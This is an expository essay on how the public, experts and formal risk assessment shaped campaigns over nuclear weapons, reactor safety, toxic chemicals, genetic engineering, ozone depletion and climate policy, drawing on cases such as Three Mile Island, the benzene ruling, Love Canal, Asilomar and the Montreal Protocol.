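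About 100 million people saw the broadcast of *The Day After*, according to Overpeck (2012) in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*. To study its effect, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked how salient nuclear war was to people and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They warn that press reports of opinion polls gave the wrong impression of the film's effect.

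In a separate survey of students, viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film. Oddly, the 316 students who had not watched it became more favourable towards nuclear war over the same period, perhaps because the publicity made them think about the subject without seeing what a war would look like. Earlier data from Schofield and Pavelchak gave these results some support, but most similar studies did not. There is less sign that the film moved people to act. It came 17 months after the New York march, and no comparable wave of protest followed it in the United States. The film showed an enormous audience the harm, but it made no demand and gave viewers nothing to do.

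### The language of the strategists

In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn attended a workshop on nuclear strategy for college teachers, then spent a year among civilian specialists in the field. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) reports that she liked many of them but was disturbed by their language. They called deaths "collateral damage" and described bombs that released less of their energy as radiation as "clean". When she asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple. She could not use the word "peace" without sounding like an activist. The closest professional term, "strategic stability", referred to the balance of weapons.

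Her best example is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and it takes two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its underground silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles:

1,000 ÷ 2 = 500

The attacker now has no missiles and the victim has 500 left, so a columnist Cohn quotes wrote that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". The calculation is correct, but it counts only missiles and omits the people in the victim's country, where a thousand nuclear weapons have just exploded. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five, which is why strategists thought such missiles tempted both sides to strike first.

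Cohn thought that nobody in the field would listen to critics unless they learned its language, but that learning it would lead them to think in it. After she learned it, she went for days discussing the weapons without thinking of the people they would burn. She also suspected that the calculations often served to justify decisions politicians had made for other reasons, in which case fluency would give critics less influence than they hoped.

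This is one observer's account, and it describes the experts more than the public. The public did speak out in the early 1980s. Forsberg had the same kind of training as the people Cohn met, yet she wrote a demand that town meetings could vote on. Expert language may exclude moral questions without preventing every expert from putting them to the public. However, the Freeze accepted some of the strategists' terms, since its first step would have left both sides' existing weapons in place.

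### Reactor risk and Three Mile Island

Nuclear power presented a different problem because the best-known expert assessment of it seemed reassuring. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show that reactors were safe. It paid for the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which was led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975.

His team had too few serious accidents to count, so they estimated the chance of each step that could lead to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps fail one time in 100 when needed, and the building then leaks one time in ten:

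0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or one in a million per year

Engineers call the branching sequence an event tree. To get the figure for the pumps, they work backwards through a fault tree, listing everything that could stop the pumps, such as a power cut or a valve left closed. Multiplying the probabilities is reliable only if the engineers account for links between failures. If the same flood breaks the pipe and cuts the pumps' electricity, the pumps might fail half the time, and the answer becomes 50 in a million.

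Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They then estimated how much radiation might escape and whom it might harm. The executive summary compared this danger with common and rare risks, including meteorites, and made reactors look extremely safe.

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review in 1977. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recalls that his committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The committee also criticised the summary's "soothing tones", which hid how uncertain the probabilities were. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis recommended using the method more widely to find weak points in reactors.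 The NRC accepted his findings in January 1979 and told its staff to be cautious. Science News reported the decision under the headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979).

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important causes of accidents, so its standing among engineers recovered. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* now treats it as the founding document of its field.

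The Three Mile Island accident discredited specialists' reassurances in the eyes of the public, even though it could also vindicate the study's list of ways in which a reactor could fail. Engineers valued that list, but most other people had heard only that failure was extremely unlikely. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recalls that specialists had said meltdowns were almost impossible. The film *The China Syndrome*, about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

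The accident opened the industry to much closer scrutiny, and some researchers who had campaigned against it later became government regulators. The accident contributed to nuclear power's decline, but American orders for new reactors had already collapsed as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how such events acquired their meaning in their 1989 article *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, which follows coverage since 1945 in four kinds of media, including television news and editorial cartoons. For many years the usual story was one of technological progress. By the time of Three Mile Island, journalists had others available. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes two that dominated coverage of the accident, one about a technology that had run out of human control and the other about companies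 and officials who had failed to answer to the public. The second is more useful to a campaign because it gives people someone to blame and suggests that closer oversight would help.

Gamson and Modigliani treat media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems rather than claiming that one simply produces the other, because people also draw on their own experience and conversations. To interpret a poll showing falling support for reactors, researchers therefore need to know what people thought the question was about. This approach is sensible, but it makes the separate effect of framing hard to measure, because a reactor accident changes media coverage and people's experience at the same time.

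### What the successful campaigns had in common

| Campaign | Demand | Part for ordinary people | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Replace one bill with another | Support through clubs and unions | Law passed |
| International control, 1946 | World control, in disputed forms | Listen, read and discuss | No agreement |
| Fallout, 1958–63 | Stop the tests | Send a tooth, protest | Tests in the atmosphere banned |
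| Freeze, 1980–84 | Stop building on both sides | Vote, march, sign | No freeze; effect on later treaties disputed |

The campaigns that made progress asked an identifiable body for a decision it could make, such as a vote on a bill or a treaty. Campaigners for international control could not do this because they disagreed about which world body should have the power. The Freeze campaign won support in town halls and state ballots but not from the White House.

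People were clearly easier to mobilise against fallout because they could see its harm in their own families, but the Freeze drew the biggest crowd over the threat of a war that had not happened. Judging from *The Day After*, vivid harm did little on its own. Having a simple task and an organisation to do it with helped more. Schools and scout troops collected baby teeth, while churches, unions and town meetings spread the Freeze. Most of these bodies existed before the scientists needed them, as Skocpol would expect. Experts were still essential because parents could not measure strontium-90 themselves.

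The clearest legislative win depended least on the public. The atomic scientists defeated the May-Johnson bill in about two months, largely by talking to undecided politicians. They had knowledge that senators wanted, and the president was willing to change his position. The Freeze campaign had the support of millions of voters, but it faced a president who was unwilling to change his.

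## What did formal risk assessment do to campaigns over pollution and genetic engineering?

In September 1962 Rachel Carson, a marine biologist who had worked for the US government, published *Silent Spring*, a book about the damage that DDT and other pesticides were doing to birds, fish and possibly people. She wrote for general readers but included more than 50 pages of references, and she asked who had the right to decide that everyone should live among these chemicals. Manufacturers attacked the book, but President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported it in May 1963.

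Action on DDT took another nine years. A few scientists and a lawyer founded the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967 to fight the pesticide in court. In 1972, after seven months of hearings, a government examiner recommended keeping DDT on the market. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), overruled him and banned nearly all uses. They disagreed partly about the facts and partly about which side should lose when the facts were in doubt.

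By then the environment had become a mass cause. On 22 April 1970 about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. Senator Gaylord Nelson had proposed it, and a small national office left most of the planning to local teachers, students and clubs. That year an activist group labelled twelve members of Congress the "Dirty Dozen" for their poor environmental records, and seven lost their seats. The Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0. By 1976 Congress had also passed laws on workplaces, water, endangered species and toxic chemicals. Earth Day doesn't account for all of this, since concern was already rising and President Nixon had signed a major environmental law on 1 January 1970.

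The new laws set ambitious goals in ordinary language. The Clean Air Act, for example, required an "ample margin of safety" against dangerous pollutants. Voters could understand that phrase, but officials had to turn it into a number.

### The benzene decision

Toxicologists assumed that a small enough dose of an ordinary poison did no harm. They estimated a safe dose by dividing the largest dose with no visible effect on laboratory animals by 100, because people might be ten times as sensitive as animals, and some people ten times as sensitive as others. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) traces this rule to two government scientists in the early 1950s. Many researchers thought the rule failed for cancer, because a single molecule of a carcinogen might start a tumour. If so, officials had to ban the substance or say how much risk they would accept.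 In 1958, Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in animals.

Bans became harder to apply in the 1970s, as laboratories found many more carcinogens and chemists learned to detect smaller traces of them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a policy of setting the workplace limit for a carcinogen as low as it could without ruining the industry, unless somebody proved that a certain level was safe. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, a component of petrol that causes leukaemia at high doses, from 10 parts per million (ppm) of air to 1 ppm.

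The oil industry sued, and in July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. In the lead opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) wrote that OSHA had to find a "significant" risk at the old limit before lowering it, because "safe" does not mean free of all risk. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

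The evidence about low doses was limited. One study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 Dow Chemical workers, where 0.2 were expected, but the three had probably handled other carcinogens. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA replied that nobody could calculate the benefit precisely and that the law required it to protect workers anyway. It estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment.

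The ruling moved the burden of proof. Under OSHA's policy, uncertainty about whether a low dose was harmful had counted against employers. After 1980 it was more likely to count against workers, although Stevens let the agency lean towards caution where reputable scientists supported it. The justices also disagreed about who was entitled to decide how to treat such uncertainty. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, wrote that the lead opinion ignored the plain meaning of the law. Justice William Rehnquist, who voted against OSHA, thought Congress had avoided the hard question of weighing future deaths against costs and should have to answer it itself.

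A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the decision a major setback for the agency. But an agency could still defend a strict limit in court if it produced the required risk estimates. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a strict limit on cotton dust after OSHA had estimated how many textile workers would get lung disease at different dust levels. In 1987, after a delay of nine years, OSHA brought back the 1 ppm limit for benzene, this time with an estimate of the deaths it would prevent, and the limit has lasted.

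Workers whose risks nobody had measured did worse, since a rule that requires evidence before regulation tends to protect people whom researchers have already studied. In 1985 OSHA considered the dust in cottonseed mills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the medical experts all recommended health checks for these workers, partly to gather evidence about the true risk. The Secretary of Labor still found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower exposure limits.

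### Four steps and a dividing line

Congress was uneasy about disputes like these and asked for a study of how agencies assessed risk. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which people in the field call the Red Book, set out four steps. An invented solvent in a factory shows how they work:

1. Hazard identification: can the solvent cause cancer?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the risk grow with the dose? Suppose each ppm breathed over a working life adds a 2 in 1,000 chance of cancer.
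3. Exposure assessment: who breathes it, and how much? Suppose 500 workers breathe 5 ppm.
4. Risk characterisation: what is the overall risk, and how uncertain is it?

500 × 5 × 0.002 = 5 extra cancers

The second step is usually the weakest. The figure of 2 in 1,000 would probably come from animals or workers who received much higher doses, and the assessor must decide how to extend it downwards. If she draws a straight line to zero, she gets five cancers. If she assumes that the body copes with anything below 10 ppm, she gets none. The data often can't settle the matter. The committee called such decisions science-policy choices and told agencies to publish their standard assumptions in advance, so that nobody could adjust them to reach a convenient answer. (People who design AI evaluations also have to choose what to test before they have a score.)

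Deciding what to do about the five cancers was a separate activity, which the committee called risk management. In risk management, officials could consider cost, technology and the law. The committee wanted officials to distinguish clearly between assessment and management but advised against putting them in separate organisations. It also rejected a proposal for one scientific body to do all the assessments. The National Research Council cites critics who say that agencies separated the two procedures anyway, and that this harmed both.

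The dividing line made it easier to see where science stopped, but it also made some objections harder to raise. The Red Book's definition of risk assessment, which the National Research Council's *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* repeats, covers only the possible health effects of exposure. Like the calculation for the invented chemical plant, the four steps leave out who agreed to the danger and who profits from it. Most of the committee's 14 members were university researchers or consultants. One came from a union, one from a chemical company and one from a conservation foundation, but none came from a residents' group.

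The new method spread quickly. In 1980 the EPA had already published water quality criteria for 64 contaminants, the first time it applied its numerical procedures to a large number of carcinogens. It issued guidelines for assessing cancer risks in 1986 and came to use risk assessment for pesticides, drinking water and waste sites, much as Porter would expect of an agency under attack.

### Slow rules and Washington offices

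In the 20 years after the 1970 Clean Air Act, the EPA listed only eight toxic air pollutants and set standards for seven. The National Research Council blames this mainly on the Act's phrase "ample margin of safety" rather than on formal risk assessment. The phrase might have required zero emissions of any carcinogen without a safe dose. In 1987 a federal court told the EPA to decide first what risk was acceptable. The agency settled on a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

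Congress changed the order in 1990. It named 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to require good control technology first, leaving risk calculations mainly for the remaining danger. Supporters say this approach allows faster action. Critics say it can leave some risks too high and push others needlessly low. Both criticisms seem fair, but legislators had evidently lost patience with the slower approach. Some critics of risk assessment had told the Council that it consumed too many resources and that, with no good way to settle disputes, arguments over the results could go on for ever.

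People who wanted to take part in those arguments needed lawyers and scientists. According to the sociologists Robert Mitchell, Angela Mertig and Riley Dunlap, the main national environmental groups had two full-time lobbyists in Washington in 1969 and 88 in 1985. These are the kind of staff-led organisations whose rise worries Skocpol, although several also had large paying memberships. Their staff achieved things that a march could not, such as the 1987 ruling on air pollutants, which came from a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC).

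Professionals could also use a risk assessment to alarm people. In February 1989 the NRDC estimated that eight pesticides on fruit and vegetables might eventually cause cancer in between 5,500 and 6,200 American preschool children. It blamed most of the danger on Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim, parents stopped buying apples, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food crops in the United States. The EPA thought the NRDC had greatly overstated the risk, but the episode suggests that numbers do not always calm the public. The estimate concerned children and a particular product, and parents could act on it in a supermarket.

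### Residents who counted their own sick

The Love Canal neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, surrounded a filled-in canal where the Hooker Chemical company had buried about 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 the state moved out the 239 families nearest to the canal and put up a fence. Lois Gibbs, a mother who lived outside the fence, worked with other residents to survey their neighbours and marked the illnesses on a map. The illnesses seemed to follow old streambeds, which might have carried chemicals away from the canal. Beverly Paigen, a cancer researcher, helped analyse the results, but according to Gibbs, state officials dismissed them as housewives' data.

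In May 1980 an EPA study reported damaged chromosomes in some residents. Angry homeowners then held two EPA officials in their association's office for several hours. Two days later President Carter declared an emergency that allowed about 700 more families to leave. The residents won this concession, their largest, just after some of the weakest evidence in the case appeared. The chromosome study lacked a proper control group, and other scientists soon criticised it. That December Congress passed the Superfund law, which pays to clean up waste sites.

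In Woburn, Massachusetts, residents had complained for years about their drinking water. Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"* credits a mother whose son had leukaemia with leading the early effort. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *A Retrospective Study of Woburn* says that a local clergyman, Bruce Young, asked the state to investigate. The department's records also show that a Boston hospital doctor, John Truman, had treated six children from six blocks of the town for the same kind of leukaemia, and that a department official had found raised cancer death rates.

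The sociologist Phil Brown studied both towns and called what the residents did "popular epidemiology". Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992) defines this as lay people gathering data and directing the knowledge and resources of experts to understand a disease, treat it and remove its cause. Residents choose the question and rely on experts to help answer it. Brown found that residents and professionals disagreed about what counts as good data and how strong a result must be before anyone acts on it.

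*A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002) counts 21 cases by 1986, when about 5.5 would be normal. To look for a cause, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) compared sick children with similar healthy ones and modelled how much water from two contaminated wells had reached each home. The odds that a sick child's mother had received that water during pregnancy were 8.33 times as high as for the other mothers. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk to a very large increase. The risk rose with the amount of contaminated water, and this trend was statistically significant.

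Officials had closed both wells in 1979, 18 years before this result came out, because tests had found industrial solvents in the water. They did not wait for proof that the solvents had made anyone ill. If they had insisted on it, people would have kept drinking the water for a long time.

Residents are often wrong about clusters, however. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, reviewed 428 official investigations that began with local fears about cancer. The investigators confirmed a raised rate for 72 of the 567 cancers they examined, or 13%. They linked three of those to a suspected exposure, and found a clear cause only once. This is partly because a neighbourhood has too few cases for good statistics, and Goodman and colleagues also think the standard methods have basic flaws. An investigation that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that the water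 was clean, but a health department that treated every suspected cluster as another Woburn would spend most of its money on clusters that arose by chance.

### Who lives beside the waste

In 1978 a contractor secretly sprayed oil containing PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals, along about 240 miles of North Carolina roads. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, a poor, rural and mostly Black area. When the trucks arrived in September 1982, residents and civil rights leaders lay down in front of them. Police made more than 500 arrests in about six weeks, and the state still filled the landfill.

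The protesters had nevertheless changed the argument. State engineers had said the site would not leak, but the protesters asked why the state had chosen Warren County. In 1983 a congressional investigation found that three of the four large commercial hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states were in mostly Black communities. In 1987 the United Church of Christ published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, which compared areas by postal code. People of colour made up about 24% of the population in areas with one commercial hazardous waste facility, against 12% in areas with none. Race predicted the location of these facilities better than income did.

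An assessor can miss this pattern even when every calculation is correct. Suppose ten plants each add a cancer risk of 1 in a million for the people next door, a level regulators accept. If all ten are in the same town, its residents face a risk of about 1 in 100,000, although no plant has broken a rule. Some critics had warned the National Research Council that the EPA neglected how risks from several chemicals add up.

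In 1994 researchers using smaller census areas disputed the church's finding, reporting no clear link between race and the location of waste facilities. Later studies that measured how far people lived from the facilities found a larger racial gap than the church had. It is also hard to tell whether companies chose Black neighbourhoods or whether house prices fell near the waste and poorer people moved in. This question matters less to campaigners than to historians, because the same people are exposed to the pollution either way.

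Churches and civil rights groups had taken little part in arguments about pollutant concentrations, but they joined the debate over who bears the risk. In 1990 activists wrote to ten of the largest environmental organisations and accused them of ignoring communities of colour and hiring few people from those communities. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to consider environmental justice, meaning a fair distribution of environmental harm. The order gave residents no new right to sue, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

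### Asilomar and the Cambridge citizens

The scientists who developed genetic engineering raised the alarm about it themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work.

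They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier ones would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and researchers would not do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they might be sued if an accident hurt someone, which seems to have made strict rules more attractive.

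The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Participants also did not seriously consider who would own the technology or whether the public wanted it. The narrow agenda helped the scientists agree on laboratory safety in four days, when they would hardly have agreed on eugenics. But it also meant that the people who wanted to do the experiments had defined the problem as how to do them safely. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work but complained that they were making public policy in private.

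In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky recombinant DNA experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old opponent of the university, called a public hearing, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to such experiments, which it later extended. The city then set up a board of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. Its members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor who ran an oil business. The board spent more than 100 hours on the subject, heard scientists from both sides and acted as the jury in a mock trial where the scientists questioned each other.

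In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead. It accepted the federal safety guidelines that grew out of Asilomar but added conditions, including checks for escaping organisms and a city committee to oversee the work. It also rejected the idea that scientists alone should decide which risks the public should accept. The council wrote most of the board's recommendations into law the following month. The residents largely trusted the experts' account of the danger after questioning it themselves.

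### Why safety assessments did not settle the dispute over GM crops

Europeans did not reject genetically modified (GM) food from the start. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a paste made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled as GM and cheaper than its rivals, and for a time it sold well. Later that year, American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose between them. The timing was also bad, because in March the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe.

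Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, although its own scientific committees had assessed several favourably. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The central question in the dispute was therefore whether governments had good scientific grounds for delay, although many of the reasons their citizens gave were not scientific.

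Wynne, who had interviewed the Cumbrian sheep farmers, worked on a 2001 study of focus groups in five European countries. Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit, who had decided to introduce them and who would be responsible if something went wrong. Few demanded zero risk. The groups also doubted that experts could foresee every long-term effect, and cited mad cow disease as a reason. Another laboratory test of the same crop would have done little to address most of these concerns.

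In 2003 the British government held a national debate called "GM Nation?". Local groups organised more than 600 meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires, most of them hostile to GM. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, but they had chosen to take part and did not represent the country. A representative survey that year found about 36% of people opposed to GM food and 13% in favour, with many undecided. The organisers also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue to discuss it in small groups. Most of them became more doubtful as they learned more, which is some evidence that opponents do not simply lack information, although the group was small.

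The government approved one GM maize in principle in March 2004. Its maker, Bayer, gave up the crop weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that a country could refuse to grow an approved crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without claiming it was dangerous. With this change, the EU belatedly admitted that people had been arguing about more than safety. Seventeen countries soon used the new right for all or most of their territory.

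### The case for leaving it to experts

Defenders of expert control say that an anxious public would have banned useful things, and they have a good example in recombinant DNA. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate it, scientists lobbied hard against the stricter ones, and none passed. The federal government relaxed its guidelines as the feared accidents failed to happen, which would have been much harder to do with a law written amid the fears of 1977. By 1982 patients with diabetes could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

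The same argument applies less strongly to GM crops. A large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no sign that approved GM foods were worse for health than other foods. In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 earlier studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. If those averages are roughly right, European farmers gave up real gains. But the gains varied widely by crop and were larger in poor countries, and European shoppers would have seen little of them.

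The public sometimes opposes a ban that experts propose. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Dieters and diabetics sent angry letters to Congress, which blocked the ban. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people. The protest led to a better result than the experts' proposal, probably by luck, since few of the letter writers knew the relevant biology.

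The outcome in Cambridge is harder to explain as luck. The city's board could have recommended a ban, and it had heard months of alarming testimony that it could have used to justify one, but it chose supervised research. Companies could also see from the rules what the city would expect of them. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, opened laboratories there in the early 1980s, and many others followed.

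## Why did scientific agreement bring faster action on ozone than on climate?

Governments signed a treaty to cut common industrial gases thirteen years after two chemists warned that the gases could damage the ozone layer. Scientists have warned about greenhouse gases for longer and came to agree about them at least as firmly, yet world emissions kept rising.

### Spray cans and the ozone hole

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled spray cans and cooled refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to handle. The two chemists realised that the gases would therefore last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Two reactions then follow:

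Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

American shoppers started giving up spray cans before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, and while manufacturers were still calling the theory that CFCs destroy ozone speculation. Switching was easy because they could buy a roll-on deodorant, a pump spray or a can with a different propellant. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all sprays.

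Progress then stalled. Many Americans thought the ban had solved the problem, while factories used more CFCs in foam, air conditioning and electronics cleaning. CFCs were harder to replace in these uses, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. By the mid-1980s, world CFC production had returned to roughly its 1974 level.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Newspapers soon had satellite maps of the "hole". In 1987 newspapers reported that the US interior secretary, Donald Hodel, would rather recommend hats and sunglasses than a treaty. People laughed at him, and that June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong agreement. In September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use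 of CFCs by 1999. Later amendments brought the date for a near-total ban forward to 1996 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

Science was indispensable to the ozone treaty, since nobody can see ozone or feel it disappear. But when diplomats signed the treaty, scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole, and researchers were still flying aircraft into it that month to collect the decisive measurements. The treaty therefore can't have depended on complete agreement among experts.

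Public fear about ozone loss had the most effect on spray cans, because shoppers could respond immediately by not buying them. Fear rose again after the discovery of the ozone hole, making it embarrassing for politicians to take a weak position, although there were no mass demonstrations for the Montreal Protocol.

Industry's attitude probably explains more of the timing. In 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. An environmental group's lawsuit had made new American rules likely, and DuPont wanted its European rivals to face any such rules too. It was also well placed to sell the replacements. It had told officials that substitutes for the remaining uses could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped bring about the substitutes, and these made the treaty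 affordable.

Formal risk assessment also favoured the Montreal Protocol. An analysis by the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3,500 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the agency had overestimated the benefits by a factor of 50, they would still have exceeded the costs.

### A panel for the climate

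In 1988 two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), drawing on the experience of international ozone assessments. The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Every few years, hundreds of scientists write a long report, and other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until nobody objects, while the scientists make sure it still matches the evidence. In the reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

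This procedure makes it awkward for a government to dispute a summary that its own delegates approved. But it takes years and favours statements that everyone can accept. The panel also can describe policies but not recommend them, much as the Red Book advised American agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management.

Between 2001 and 2007, the IPCC went from calling it likely to calling it very likely that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. Over the same period, the two American parties moved further apart on climate change, so a lack of agreement among scientists can't explain the delay in acting.

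Acting on ozone required a much smaller economic change than acting on climate, which explains much of the difference in speed. A few dozen companies made CFCs, whereas coal, oil and gas supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. The Montreal Protocol would cost the United States little, and in 1988 the US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0, even though it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries.

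### The bargain over cap and trade

In 2004 two political strategists, Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus, interviewed about 25 environmental leaders and published an essay called *The Death of Environmentalism*. They argued that environmental groups had defined global warming as a pollution problem, chosen technical remedies such as emission limits, and only then asked how to sell them. They pointed out that Martin Luther King is famous for describing a dream and not a nightmare, and argued that a movement that talked about jobs and investment might win over people who didn't think of themselves as environmentalists.

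Environmental justice activists replied that the essay had ignored them. They had been connecting pollution with jobs, housing and race for years, so the essay was only about certain mostly white national organisations. Those organisations still led the next big campaign, and they chose another technical remedy.

Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues tradable permits. Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tonnes, and the government issues 80 permits to each. The first can cut a tonne for $10 and the second for $50. If both cut 20 tonnes, the total cost is:

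20 × $10 + 20 × $50 = $1,200

If the first cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, emissions are the same but the cuts cost only:

40 × $10 = $400

Economists like this result, and Congress had already used the method. Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), in *The Sordid History of Congressional Acceptance and Rejection of Cap-and-Trade*, recall that Congress had great success two decades earlier when it enacted permit trading to halve the pollution that causes acid rain.

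In 2007 large companies and environmental groups formed the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to negotiate a bill to limit carbon dioxide emissions. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight* (2013), USCAP's leaders expected business to win over Republicans, whose votes they needed because Democrats from fossil-fuel states reliably voted against carbon limits. The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never voted on one, and its Democratic leader gave up in July 2010.

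*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) compares this failure with the passage of President Obama's health insurance law in March 2010. Health reformers had created Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions and community groups organised across dozens of states. HCAN had $47 million over two years and named insurance companies as the enemy. When the bill nearly failed in early 2010, local groups pressed wavering Democrats to pass it.

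Climate campaigners had plenty of money too, but they spent it differently. Specialists negotiated the details in USCAP, while other organisations ran advertisements asking the public to support action in general. One spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. Skocpol thinks these campaigns treated citizens as a background chorus. The advertisements rarely identified an opponent or explained what the bill would do for a family. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

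Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated about $175 per household in 2020. The false figure may still have been more effective politically than a sound bill that people didn't understand, because it was easy to grasp.

The negotiations also favoured the companies. They could bargain inside USCAP for better terms and still belong to trade associations that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups couldn't do the same without wrecking the partnership, so they kept compromising. In April 2010 an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm like this a focusing event, because it can put an issue on the political agenda. The explosion made agreement harder, since the bargain included concessions on oil for some senators, and no national network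 was ready to demand a better bill.

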